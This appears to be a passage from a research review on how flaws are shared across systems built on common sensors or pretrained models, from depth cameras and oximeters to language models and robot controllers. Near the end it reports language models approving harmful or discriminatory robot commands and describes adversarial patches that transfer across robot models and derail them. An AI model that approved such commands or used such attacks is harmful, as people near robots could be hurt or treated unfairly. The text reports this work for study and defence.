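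Newer systems start from larger pretrained models. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Depth Modeling for Spatial Perception*, trained one called LingBot-Depth to fill holes in real depth images using the colour image. In the developers' own tests, with 20 attempts per object, successful grasps rose from 13 to 17 for a steel cup, from 12 to 16 for a transparent cup and from 9 to 16 for a toy car. They rose from 0 to 10 for a transparent storage box. *HDCNet* (2025) reports a larger rise in success rate, from 15.6% to 75.6% over nine objects with five attempts each, but the robot grasped one reflective box only once in five attempts both before and after the depth repair.

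Cao and colleagues also had their model estimate how uncertain each repaired distance is. When software used these estimates to choose which points to examine, it calculated the positions and orientations of objects more accurately. Weighting by uncertainty also improved the average precision of the grasps it proposed.

The tests also show that a wrong distance is harder to repair than a missing one. On one dataset of transparent objects, the model's average error was 7.0% when it used its own uncertainty during the repair and 5.5% in a version that didn't. Pixels where the camera had reported a wrong distance accounted for 77.5% of the difference.

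### Correcting the sensor or adding another

Correcting a sensor's output should help every task that uses it, and depth cameras provide some direct evidence. Tan and colleagues also used LingBot-Depth's output, without retraining the model, to track a camera's movement through two indoor scenes with a lot of glass. The estimated path drifted badly with raw depth and was smoother with repaired depth. But most robot trials measure only grasping. Placing and obstacle avoidance use the same distances, so they should improve too, though perhaps by very different amounts, as the suction cup and the gripper did.

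A shared correction can introduce shared errors. *ClearGrasp* sometimes misidentified the shadow of a transparent object as another object, and that error would carry over to any task that used the repaired image. UA-Depth fills holes using a frozen pretrained vision model, which may have its own biases.

A simple software correction would not be enough to fix the oximeter. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* summarises a study by Burnett and colleagues of about 151,000 paired readings. On average, readings were 0.6 points too high in Black patients (standard deviation 9.1 points) and 0.2 points too low in White patients (standard deviation 6.3 points). Subtracting 0.8 points from every Black patient's reading would align the averages but leave the larger scatter, which also causes low oxygen to be missed.

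The other approach is to add a sensor that works in a different way. An arterial blood test can check an oximeter, and the studies of bias all depend on it, but it is painful and measures oxygen at only one moment. Agreement with one test also doesn't make later oximeter readings safe to rely on. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, a study of US veterans, found that when an oximeter had recently agreed with an arterial test, its next normal reading was fairly trustworthy in White patients but less so in Black patients.

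Switching a robot to a different kind of camera may not avoid the flaw. In tests by Tan and colleagues, an Orbbec camera that projects infrared light and a ZED camera that compares ordinary images both lost large areas of the same glass walls and mirrors. Colour images can also mislead software because, as *TransGraspNet* (2026) explains, texture visible through glass can look like part of the object's shape. *MG-Grasp* (2026) used no depth sensor and reconstructed objects from four colour images. Its success rate was 87.5% (35 of 40 attempts) in its main test but 55% (11 of 20) with transparent objects. The method is still useful when a depth camera detects almost nothing, but the drop suggests that it shares much of the depth camera's weakness.

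Touch and ultrasound don't rely on light, so they should fail on different objects than a depth camera does. As a made-up example, suppose a depth camera misses 40% of the glasses on a table and an ultrasonic sensor misses 5%. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss only 2%. If the second sensor is instead another depth camera that misses 90% of the glasses the first one missed, 36% remain undetected. None of the grasping trials above tested such a combination. An ultrasonic sensor gives only a rough idea of an object's shape, so it would probably help more with avoiding a glass than with picking it up.

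The robot also has to use the second sensor when the first shows nothing unusual. If it touches only what the camera shows, it will never touch the glass that appears as bare table. Similarly, an oximeter reading of 93% gives a doctor little reason to order an arterial test, so a patient whose true saturation is 89% may never have one. A robot could avoid this by sweeping an ultrasonic sensor over every surface before it puts anything down, though each task would take longer.

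## Pretrained models: which biases survive and whether failures coincide

Software that repairs depth images or recognises hands, cups or faces often starts from a pretrained vision model. If that model has a bias, a developer may hope that fine-tuning on good data will remove it. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple reason why it might not.

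### Why fine-tuning can leave a bias in place

Their argument concerns a linear model, which multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the weights a little after each example. For an example with features $x$ and correct answer $y$, it subtracts a small multiple of

$$(\text{prediction} - y)\,x$$

Every adjustment is therefore a multiple of some training example, so the total change to the weights lies in the span of the target data, meaning the directions reachable by scaling and adding the examples. If there are fewer examples than features, the span misses some directions, and the pretrained weights don't change along them.

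For example, suppose the household robot detects hands with a score of $w_1$ times "finger shape" plus $w_2$ times "wristwatch". The score should be 1 for a hand and 0 for anything else. Most hands in the pretraining photographs belonged to adults wearing watches, and pretraining ended with $w_1 = 0.2$ and $w_2 = 0.8$. A hand with a watch scores 1, but a hand without one scores only 0.2.

The developers fine-tune the detector on pictures of bare hands, whose features are (1, 0). Each adjustment is a multiple of (1, 0), so the first weight rises to 1 and the second stays at 0.8. The robot now recognises an infant's bare hand, but it also gives a score of 0.8 to a watch lying on the kitchen counter and refuses to wipe there. More pictures of bare hands wouldn't fix this, but pictures of a watch by itself, labelled 0, would, because their features (0, 1) let gradient descent bring the second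 weight down to 0.

A detector can fit the new data perfectly and still be biased. Suppose the only target picture shows a hand with a half-hidden watch, so the hand feature is 1 and the watch feature is 0.5. Gradient descent moves the hand weight from 0.2 to 0.52 and the watch weight from 0.8 to 0.96. The picture then scores exactly 1, but the detector puts more weight on watches than before.

More varied data can span every direction, but a bias may still last a long time. In a linear model with squared error, gradient descent reduces error more slowly in directions where the data vary less. If each step removes 10% of the error in one direction, it removes only 0.1% in a direction with a hundredth of the variance, so about 90% of the error there remains after 100 steps.

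### Yellow squares, dogs and faces

Salman and colleagues tested whether real image networks behave similarly. They added a yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and trained a network on the modified collection. They then adapted the network to other tasks whose training images had no squares, and counted how often adding a square made it misclassify an image it had previously got right.

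With frozen features, where developers freeze the pretrained weights and train only a new final layer, the square consistently caused more errors across the target tasks than it did in networks pretrained on clean photographs. Full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. Most of the tests used the ResNet-18 architecture, and the other architectures tested seemed more robust under full fine-tuning.

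The researchers replaced the final layer with a random one, so the bias must have survived in the earlier layers, which still responded to the square. Adding squares to more of the dog photographs made the original network more sensitive to the square, but the adapted network showed no such trend. A developer may therefore learn little about the adapted model from the strength of the bias in the original.

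The researchers also tried to remove the bias by adding squares at random to target images of every class, so that a square gave no information about the right answer. Full fine-tuning on these images removed the bias, but part of it remained when the features were frozen.

Natural biases were harder to remove. In one experiment, people appeared in the pretraining images of dogs but not of cats. The researchers then fine-tuned the network on 485 images of dogs and 485 of cats, none of which contained people. The presence of a person still strongly affected the network's predictions, with both frozen features and full fine-tuning.

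In another experiment, researchers pretrained a network to classify 10,000 celebrity faces as old or young. The faces were of 4,000 old men, 4,000 young women, 1,000 young men and 1,000 old women. The researchers then adapted the network to three new sets, which were 100%, 80% and 50% women. In each set, half the faces of each gender were old. Whether the researchers froze the features or fine-tuned the whole network, it relied on gender more than a network pretrained on balanced faces did, on all three sets.

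Full fine-tuning on balanced data removed the bias tied to the yellow square but not the one linking gender and age. This may be because the square is a single artificial mark, whereas many facial features relate to both age and gender. A network can't ignore all of these features because it needs some of them to judge age.

These experiments used biases that the researchers had planted or strengthened, but ordinary ImageNet networks have some of their own. A pattern of chain links makes them more likely to predict "chainlink fence", as a yellow circle does for "tennis ball". Salman and colleagues fine-tuned such a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes that include neither object. When they laid the chain pattern or the circle over the test images, the network's predictions shifted heavily towards particular classes. Networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 did not show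 this shift. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a shortage of examples can't fully explain why the biases survived fine-tuning.

### Two text tasks in which the new data mattered more

Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) reached a more reassuring conclusion about pretraining in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on two tasks. One was to identify people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies, which covered 28 occupations. The other was to detect toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia discussion pages. Classifiers for this second task tend to flag harmless comments that mention certain groups.

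For each task, they compared bias in the pretrained model (upstream) with bias in the fine-tuned classifier (downstream). In the first task, upstream bias was how strongly RoBERTa associated an occupation with "she" rather than "he". Downstream bias was the rate at which the classifier correctly identified that occupation from biographies with she/her pronouns, divided by the rate for he/him. They then changed the pretrained model by adding random noise to its word representations, using an algorithm to remove gender associations, or replacing all its weights with random ones, as if it had never been pretrained.

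These changes made little difference downstream. The classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a he/him biography as from a she/her one, however much gender bias the algorithm removed. Models without pretraining learned much the same disparities from the biographies alone.

A regression helped separate the two sources of bias. A 10% increase in an occupation's share of she/her biographies went with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of correct answers, compared with a change of only 0.5% for reducing upstream bias by as much as the algorithm did for nurses. For toxic comments, a 10% increase in the share of toxic mentions of a group went with a 6.3% increase in false alarms, compared with 3.7% for a large increase in the pretrained model's negative associations with the group.

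Before any intervention, upstream and downstream bias were moderately correlated, at 0.43 for the biographies and 0.59 for the comments. Steed and colleagues attribute most of the correlation to a common cause. Stereotypes about surgeons and nurses appear in both the pretraining text and the biographies, so a classifier can learn them from either.

But another result in the same study is much closer to that of the image experiments. The researchers deleted every comment that mentioned one of the identity terms and trained the toxicity classifier on the rest. The correlation between the resulting bias and the original pattern was 0.09 without pretraining and 0.93 with it. The pretrained classifier treated the single word "gay" as toxic, probably because of how people had used the word in the pretraining text.

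Balancing the pronouns within each occupation didn't help the pretrained model much either. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated both tasks with a different model, BERT, and got mostly similar results. Words such as "mother" can reveal gender even when the pronouns are gone, so they cleaned the biographies more effectively by deleting the 75 words that BERT represented as most similar to "he" or "she". Bias in the pretrained model then fell for every occupation. Balanced data can therefore still contain associations that a pretrained model uses, and developers may have to examine the model's representations to find them.

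### Correcting the shared model once

Correcting the shared model upstream would be the ideal remedy for amortized misspecification, because developers could repair it once and reuse the repair. One debiasing algorithm failed in two tasks, but that doesn't rule out upstream correction. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) got better results in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* by reducing the bias while training RoBERTa on a related task.

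They began with hate-speech detectors, which often flag innocent sentences such as "I am a Muslim". While training a detector on one set of posts, they penalised it for relying on the names of groups. They then discarded its final layer and fine-tuned the rest on another set without the penalty. The table shows how unevenly the resulting detectors raised false alarms about different groups in 77,000 test sentences. Lower scores are better. Gab and Stormfront are the websites the posts came from.

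| Training | Final task: Gab | Final task: Stormfront |
|---|---|---|
| Final task only, no correction | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Other website first, no correction | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Other website first, with correction | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| Final task only, with correction there | 4.2 | 3.8 |

The correction carried over, but most of the improvement came from the extra training, and correcting the final task directly worked much better. The scores also varied between runs by more than the drop from 14.0 to 12.2. The evidence was stronger when both stages used posts from the same source, Gab, where the upstream correction lowered the score from 17.7 to 10.0.

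In another test, Jin and colleagues trained a model on occupations while correcting for gender bias, then fine-tuned it to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The resulting model was more biased than one trained only on the pronoun task, though less biased than one first trained on occupations without the correction. Trying to correct three kinds of bias in a single upstream model also gave unstable results.

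Freezing the corrected model preserved the repair in the detector that moved from Stormfront to Gab, whose score fell to 7.8. In the opposite direction, the score rose from 6.9 to 8.2, and the detector wrongly flagged about 35% of harmless newspaper sentences instead of 19%. The researchers suggest that a frozen model has less capacity to learn the new task and so relies on simple, misleading cues. Freezing therefore seems to preserve flaws better than repairs, though the evidence for repairs comes from only three transfers.

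### Adapting a model with prompts

Many developers now adapt a language model by writing instructions or examples into its prompt, which leaves every weight unchanged. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, examined whether bias persists when models are adapted this way. The researchers tested Falcon 40B, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 3 on 3,160 sentences that each mention two occupations and contain a pronoun. The model has to decide which person the pronoun refers to.

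Researchers measured how much more often each model chose each of 40 occupations when the pronoun was male than when it was female. They measured this first from the probabilities the model gave to possible continuations, then from its answers to prompts with or without worked examples. The biases measured in these two ways had a correlation of at least 0.94 in every model. For questions about other characteristics, the correlation ranged from as low as 0.42 for nationality to at least 0.98 for age.

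A high correlation means that the same occupations remain the most biased, but not that the bias stays as large. If a prompt halved the bias of every occupation, the correlation would be exactly 1. An ordinary prompt roughly halved average bias in the larger Llama model, from 22% to about 10%. In the smaller model, adding 100 worked examples that went against stereotypes reduced average bias from 28% to 15%. The examples were chosen more often from the most biased occupations, but the correlation was still 0.91.

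Instructions to avoid bias barely changed the smaller Llama model's behaviour. A method that first replaced gendered words with neutral placeholders reduced that model's average bias to under 6%, but barely changed the pattern of bias in Mistral and Falcon. Sivakumar and colleagues also tried false statements that reverse the stereotypes, such as that all flutists are men and all drummers are women. These reversed the pattern of bias in three models, but Falcon's correlation was still 0.87.

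The study makes no claim about causes, but its design rules out more possible causes than fine-tuning does, because the model is the same before and after adaptation. A prompt that works repairs only the application that uses it, just as a penalty in one task's reward affects only that task.

### How much the method of adaptation explains

The table shows that the survival of a bias does not follow a simple rule in which prompts and frozen features preserve it and full fine-tuning removes it. A cue here is anything a model has wrongly learned to rely on, such as a yellow square or a pronoun.

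| Adaptation | Weights that change | New data without the cue | New data in which the cue is balanced or random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | None | Pattern of bias mostly stays | Pattern mostly stays, size can fall |
| Frozen features | Final layer only | Bias stays | Bias stays, at least in part |
| Full fine-tuning | All | Bias often stays, sometimes weaker | Removed the square, but not gender bias in faces or biographies |

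The fine-tuning method matters, as the yellow square shows most clearly. But the two studies that seem to disagree most, one on images and one on biographies, both used full fine-tuning.

The two teams asked slightly different questions. Salman and colleagues mostly used target data that could not have taught the network the bias, so any remaining bias must have come from pretraining. Steed and colleagues fine-tuned on biographies and comments that also contained the bias. A model could learn it from that data without pretraining, so removing only one source would make little difference. When they removed mentions of the groups from the fine-tuning data, pretraining determined most of the remaining pattern.

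Differences in measurement may also explain some of the disagreement. Sivakumar and colleagues used the same measure for upstream and downstream bias. They point out that earlier studies of language models usually measured the two differently, which can hide a relationship between them. None of the studies varied the method, the data and the measure together, so it's hard to say how much each contributes.

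For a developer, the most useful question is probably whether the new data contain examples that contradict the bias.

### Measuring whether the same people lose out

A bias that survives in several applications doesn't necessarily make them fail in the same cases. One may misread young men and another old women. *Picking on the Same Person* measures the overlap with a homogenization ratio. If $k$ systems have failure rates $f_1$ to $f_k$, the ratio is

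$$H = \frac{P(\text{all } k \text{ systems fail the same person})}{f_1 f_2 \cdots f_k}$$

Suppose two systems each fail 100 out of 1,000 people. If their failures were independent, the two groups would overlap by about 10 people. If they overlap by 40, $H$ is 40/10 = 4. An $H$ of 1 means no more overlap than chance would produce.

Dividing by the chance rate makes it possible to compare accurate systems with inaccurate ones, but the result needs care. For two systems with the same failure rate $f$, the correlation between failures is

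$$\text{corr} = \frac{f(H-1)}{1-f}$$

With $f$ at 10%, an $H$ of 4 gives a correlation of 0.33. With $f$ at 1%, the same $H$ gives only 0.03.

The ratio can also stay high while the harm falls. Suppose the figures are those of the earlier example of two models adapted from one network, but the network handles 2% of people badly and each model fails only those people, half the time. As before, joint failures are 50 times as common as expected by chance, so $H$ is 50. If better fine-tuning cuts each model's failure rate on those people from 50% to 10%, the joint failure rate drops from 0.5% to 0.02%, but $H$ is still 50, because the same 2% of people bear all the failures. Anyone using the ratio should therefore report the joint failure rate beside it.

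### Shared data and shared models

*Picking on the Same Person* first tested the effect of sharing training data. One dataset described 1,000 German credit contracts, with two outcomes to predict for each. Another came from a US census survey, with three outcomes to predict for each person, concerning their job, income and health insurance. The researchers either trained the models for every outcome on the same people or trained each model on a different random sample of the same size.

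Sharing the sample generally raised the ratio across several datasets and four kinds of model. Average error rates were almost identical in the two conditions, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the difference. There were exceptions, partly because few people suffer failures from every model, which makes the ratio unstable. The difference shrank with larger samples, since two large random samples from the same population are similar.

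In the census data, the overlap was clearer for individuals than for racial groups, whose ratios were close to 1. An audit that compares groups could therefore miss people whom every system fails for reasons unrelated to race.

The tests of shared models used photographs of celebrities. One system had to detect earrings and another necklaces. The researchers trained such pairs in three ways: from scratch, by training a final layer on CLIP's frozen features, and by fine-tuning all of CLIP. If sharing a pretrained model caused shared failures, the pairs trained from scratch should have had the lowest ratio.

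The systems trained from scratch had the highest ratio, followed by those using frozen features and then those with full fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that the systems trained from scratch learned the same peculiarities because they had seen only the celebrity photographs. CLIP had learned from a far larger and more varied collection, which may have protected the systems built on it. This fits the results on shared data, because systems trained from scratch on the same photographs are hardly independent. The experiment shows that sharing CLIP can be better than sharing a small dataset, but it doesn't compare CLIP with separate models trained on separate large datasets.

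A similar test with RoBERTa covered four text tasks, including classifying film reviews and detecting hate speech. The tasks used different texts, so the researchers could compare failures only by gender, not by individual. Again, frozen features produced more overlap in failures than full fine-tuning.

They also tried BitFit, which changes only a small set of numbers called bias parameters (the term is unrelated to unfairness). The resulting systems shared 99.92% of their weights, yet their failures overlapped about as much as those of fully fine-tuned systems. Counting shared weights is therefore a poor way to predict shared failures, apparently because changing fewer than one weight in a thousand was enough to make the systems respond differently.

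Frozen features were more likely than full fine-tuning to preserve the yellow square, and they led to more overlap between failures in both images and text. Full fine-tuning therefore seems to lower $s$, the chance in the earlier model that a shared flaw makes a given task fail, though the studies measured persistence and overlap in different systems.

### Errors shared by different companies' language models

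*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that consulting models from different companies is enough to avoid shared failures. It measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. With four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, but also between more accurate models.

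The last result means that better models don't necessarily make better checks on each other. The paper acknowledges that part of this result may arise because some wrong answers are nearly right, and good models may both prefer those. The measure differs from the homogenization ratio because it covers only the questions that both models get wrong. Two models might rarely fail together but always give the same wrong answer when they do. Goel and colleagues proposed another measure in 2025, which also uses the models' correct answers and the probabilities they assign.

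Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where people predict future events. Each error was the model's probability minus the eventual outcome, with Yes counted as 1 and No as 0. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 across the three pairs. It was 0.78 after removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

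Spiro concludes that the three models are almost a single forecaster, and compares the figure with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. But the calculation raises the correlation by itself, because both models' errors contain the same outcome. Let $V$ be the variance of the outcomes, and suppose two forecasters guess at random, independently of each other and of the truth, with a variance of $\sigma^2$. The correlation between their errors is

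$$\frac{V}{V + \sigma^2}$$

If 40% of the questions resolve as Yes and the guesses have a standard deviation of 0.2, $V$ is 0.24, $\sigma^2$ is 0.04, and the correlation is 0.86. Two random guessers would therefore have a higher correlation than the three language models did. A better test would calculate the correlation separately for questions that resolved Yes and those that resolved No. The outcome is constant within each group, so random guessers would have a correlation of zero.

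The figure of 0.77 does show how little a user gains by averaging the models. For three forecasters with equally variable errors and a correlation of $\rho$, the average is worth as much as

$$\frac{3}{1 + 2\rho}$$

independent ones. At 0.77, that is about 1.2 (the paper gives 1.3), and averaging reduces the variance of the error by only 15%. This holds whether the correlation comes from shared flaws or from events that were hard for anyone to predict.

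All three models overestimated the chance of Yes, which is better evidence of a shared flaw. The average overestimate was 7 percentage points for Claude, 12 for GPT-4o and 14 for Gemini. Human forecasters on the site showed a similar pattern of errors across subjects before ChatGPT existed, so the models may have learned it from what people write. That comparison covers only five subject areas, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

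Spiro found no clear sign that the models' errors had spread to the site's forecasters since then, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. These forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them. The models are now old, and their successors may lean less towards Yes. If they don't, a user who compares two models' forecasts will often see both give a similar probability that is too high.

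## Robots that share a pretrained model

A robot usually acts on its model's output at once, so a flaw from pretraining can cause a bad movement before anyone can stop it. By contrast, a person who asks two language models for a forecast can ignore both answers.

### An arm guided by CLIP

In *Robots Enact Malignant Stereotypes*, Hundt, Agnew and colleagues (2022) ran what they believed were the first experiments on whether a robot acts out the social biases of a pretrained model. They audited CLIPort, a robot-arm controller that relies on CLIP, the image-text model that mistook an apple labelled "iPod" for an iPod. They cite five robotics papers that had already built on CLIP for tasks such as rearranging objects on a table and finding things around a house. OpenAI's documentation described any deployed use of CLIP as out of scope.

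CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers, $u$, and a piece of text into another list of the same length, $v$. Training pushes the lists for a picture and its caption towards the same direction. The similarity between them is

$$\frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

which is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction. With lists of only two numbers, the words "yellow block" might become (0.6, 0.8), a picture of a yellow block (0.8, 0.6) and a picture of a blue one (1, 0). The yellow block then scores 0.96 and the blue one 0.60.

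CLIPort passes features from CLIP, whose weights stay frozen, to a second network trained on demonstrations. That network picks one point in an overhead image where the arm should grasp and another where it should release, rather than simply choosing the object with the highest score. It still steers the arm towards whatever best fits the words, which works well for a yellow block. If the command is to pick up the "doctor block" and the two blocks on the table carry photographs of faces, neither photograph shows whether the person is a doctor, but one will usually fit the word slightly better.

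Hundt and colleagues gave a simulated arm this kind of choice. They used photographs of 597 people who had classified themselves as Asian, Black, Latino or White, and as male or female. In each trial, the arm had two blocks in front of it, with faces from different groups, and received one of 62 commands of the form "pack the … block in the brown box". The missing word could be a colour, an occupation, a religion, a racial identity, a judgment such as "good" or "ugly", or a slur.

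Over 1.3 million trials, the arm put blocks with men's faces in the box about 50% of the time and blocks with women's faces about 40% of the time. It placed White faces more often than Asian, Latino or Black ones. Of the 28 pairwise comparisons between groups, 27 showed a statistically significant difference. With so many trials, even a gap of less than one percentage point can be significant, so the sizes of the gaps matter more than the number of significant ones. The largest gap was 11.7 points.

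Particular words also changed the arm's choices. Relative to White men, the arm picked Black men about 10% more often for "criminal block" than for "person block", and Latino men about 10% more often for "janitor block". It was less likely to pick women of any group for "doctor", and more likely to pick Black women and Latinas for "homemaker".

These shifts are the best evidence that the bias came from CLIP. Contrast or lighting in the photographs might explain why the arm preferred blocks showing men in general, but not why changing one word altered the preference. The arm's own training, which consisted of moving household objects, is unlikely to have taught it a stereotype about janitors.

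But Hundt and colleagues compared the robot only with an immobilised one, which never discriminated because it never moved. To measure how much CLIP contributed, they would have needed to test the same arm with a different image-text model, or with none. They also audited only one of the robots built on CLIP. So the study makes it likely that one robot inherited a bias, but doesn't show that several inherited the same one.

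### Robots directed by language models

Developers have since tested general-purpose language models for deciding whether and how a robot should carry out a request. King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025) describes a study with Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Birmingham that examined how such models respond in everyday settings, such as a kitchen or an older person's home. Some requests involved physical harm, abuse or crime, and the models had access to personal details such as a person's nationality or religion.

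Every model was prone to discrimination and approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. The models overwhelmingly approved an order to take away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane. Several judged it acceptable or feasible for a robot to threaten office workers with a kitchen knife, photograph someone in the shower without consent or steal credit card details. One proposed that the robot's face should show disgust at people identified as Christian, Muslim or Jewish.

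The models could all have failed without sharing a flaw. If each model wrongly approved 5% of harmful commands, independently of the others, a test with 60 commands would catch about 95% of models in at least one mistake. The wheelchair result is stronger evidence of a shared flaw because so many models got the same command wrong. They may all have learned from text with little information about what losing a wheelchair means to its user. The announcement does not name the models or give separate results for each, so it is unclear how much their other failures overlap. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may refuse more of these requests.

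### One checkpoint for many tasks and bodies

A vision-language-action model is a single system that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. A vision encoder extracts features from the image, and a further layer converts them into a form that a language model can process alongside the instruction. A final part turns the language model's output into a movement, often represented by seven numbers: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper.

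OpenVLA is a widely used public example with 7 billion parameters. Anyone can download a checkpoint (a saved copy of its weights) and fine-tune it on their own demonstrations of a new task. Its vision encoder combines two older pretrained networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP, so some of its flaws may come from them.

The same approach works for new bodies. RDT, another such model, learned from 46 collections of robot recordings containing more than a million movement sequences. Its developers then needed only 6,000 recordings to fine-tune it for two-armed robots, according to *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Starting from scratch for each robot would presumably take far more.

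### One pattern that disrupts many tasks

The drawback of this saving is that a weakness in the public checkpoint may survive in the models built from it. Since November 2025, several teams have tested whether this happens by using adversarial patterns, images designed to mislead a model when they appear in the camera's view.

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, assumed an attacker who has an OpenVLA checkpoint but doesn't know the victim models' weights or fine-tuning data. They made one pattern using simulated tasks and another using footage of real robots, each covering about 5% of the image. They tested both in LIBERO, a simulator whose four groups of ten tasks are called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. The table shows average success rates.

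| Victim | No pattern | Pattern from simulation | Pattern from real footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One OpenVLA descendant, fine-tuned on all four groups | 98.25% | 5.75% | 40.25% |
| Four OpenVLA descendants, each fine-tuned on one group | 97% | 43.5% | 61.5% |
| π0, from a different family | 92% | 86% | 83.5% |

π0 has a different backbone, training data and training method from OpenVLA, and it lost far less than OpenVLA's descendants. This is what one would expect if the weakness came mainly from a shared ancestor.

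The attacker made the simulation pattern using only Long tasks, so three of the four single-group victims had learned tasks the attacker never saw. Their success rates fell from 98% to 66%, 43% and 62%, while the rate for the victim trained on Long tasks fell from 94% to 3%. The pattern made from real footage also harmed the Long victim most, leaving it at 27% while the others stayed between 69% and 76%. The Long victim's larger drop may therefore be due to Long tasks offering more chances to go wrong, rather than to shared task data.

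Sharing one fine-tuned model across all four groups also seems to have made the attacks more effective. The shared model did slightly better than the four separate models under normal conditions but much worse with either pattern. Lu and colleagues also tried six older kinds of attack, each made in the same two ways, and the shared model did worse in 11 of the 12 comparisons. This may be because the separately fine-tuned models were, as they describe them, further from the attacker's checkpoint.

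In *VLA-Hijack*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a pattern on 12 models in the same simulator, four each from the OpenVLA, UniVLA and CronusVLA families. The attacker used only the OpenVLA model for Spatial tasks. Average failure rates rose from 26% to 99.9% for OpenVLA, from 5% to 74% for UniVLA, and from 8% to 21% for CronusVLA. Failure rates under attack also varied widely within the UniVLA family, from 25% on Goal tasks to 100% on Object tasks.

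Transfer also worked in reverse, as a pattern made from UniVLA's Object model caused failure rates of at least 90% in all four OpenVLA models. Fu and colleagues chose the three families because they produce movements in different ways, which leaves open whether OpenVLA and UniVLA have a similar vision encoder or a common ancestor. The result supports inheritance if they do; otherwise, separate pretraining can produce much the same weakness.

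π0's resistance to OpenVLA's pattern doesn't mean it is robust in general. Wang, Li and Xu (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, tested patterns made for π0 itself. Using only Spatial tasks, they made one with the method of Fu and colleagues, and it cut π0's average success across all four groups from 92% to 21%. One made with the method of Lu and colleagues cut it only to 76%. A company that switched from OpenVLA to π0 would therefore escape patterns made for OpenVLA better than patterns made for its new model.

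### Tests on real robots

Most of this evidence comes from simulation. Lu and colleagues also placed their patterns in front of a real robot, which failed at all three tasks they tried, but they describe this test as qualitative. Fu and colleagues reported only simulation results.

Yang and colleagues ran a larger physical test, using a patterned ball of 3-centimetre radius instead of a flat image. On a two-armed robot performing five tasks, the ball reduced average success from 60% to 28% with π0 and from 43% to 18% with RDT. Success fell on all five tasks, by between 18 and 40 percentage points.

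This test gives little evidence about inheritance, because the team had designed the ball against both models. It does show that one object can disrupt two different models, so a factory that ran both couldn't assume that one would keep working when the other failed. In simulation, success fell by 31 to 40 percentage points when all three of the robot's cameras could see the ball, but by 14 to 19 when only one could.

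### Why the weakness carries over

Lu and colleagues compared the visual features that the attacker's model and a victim model produced from the same images. A single linear map from one set of features to the other explained about 65% of the variation. The two models therefore represent scenes similarly, despite their different training data.

If a linear map relates the features, a change in one model has to cause some change in the other. Let $\Delta_p$ be how far a pattern moves the public model's features and $\Delta_v$ how far it moves the victim's. Then

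$$\Delta_v \ge \sigma\,\Delta_p - \varepsilon$$

where $\sigma$ is the smallest factor by which the map scales a change in any direction, and $\varepsilon$ limits the part of the change that the map misses. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, $\varepsilon$ is 2 and the public model's features move by 10, the victim's move by at least 3. If $\sigma$ is close to zero, the inequality guarantees nothing. It also concerns features, and a robot may still complete its task after its features have moved.

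Fu and colleagues suggest a more specific explanation, which is that a model has to find the robot's arm in the image before it can plan a movement, whatever the task. They noticed that earlier patterns had often come to resemble parts of a robot arm, although nobody had designed them to. Wang and colleagues examined the features and found that some patterns looked like a second arm to the vision encoder, while others made the real arm harder to recognise.

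An ordinary picture of a robot arm raised the average failure rate of the OpenVLA models from 26% to 50%. It barely affected the other two families, whose failure rates rose to only about 10%. So the confusion over arms is stronger in some models than in others, and a designed pattern exploits more than a resemblance to an arm.

Fine-tuning may leave this weakness in place for the same reason it left biases in the earlier image networks. Demonstrations of folding towels or stacking cups normally show one real arm and no imitation, so the model can fit them without learning to tell the two apart. If that is right, another thousand ordinary demonstrations wouldn't help much, but adding some with pictures of arms in the background might.

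### Checking the camera against the joints

A robot has another way to find its arm. Sensors in the joints measure their angles, a sense called proprioception, and a printed pattern can't change those readings. Wang and colleagues built a defence on this difference:

1. From the joint angles, the shape of the arm and the position of the camera, it calculates where the arm should appear in the image.
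2. It finds the regions of the image whose features look most like a robot arm to the model.
3. If the two disagree by too much, it hides the most suspicious regions from the vision encoder, a few at a time, until they agree or it reaches a limit.

The disagreement score is

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_k \pi_k d_k^2}$$

where $\pi_k$ is region $k$'s share of the arm-like evidence and $d_k$ is its distance from where the arm should be. Suppose 1% of the evidence normally lies five regions away from the arm and the rest lies on it. $D$ is then 0.5. If a pattern attracts 40% of the evidence to a spot ten regions away, $D$ rises to 6.3.

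The next table gives success rates in simulation, averaged over the four groups of LIBERO tasks. The second arm was a robot arm that the team added to the scene.

| Model | What the camera sees | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Normal scene | 68% | 68% |
| OpenVLA | Pattern made with the method of Fu and colleagues | 2% | 62% |
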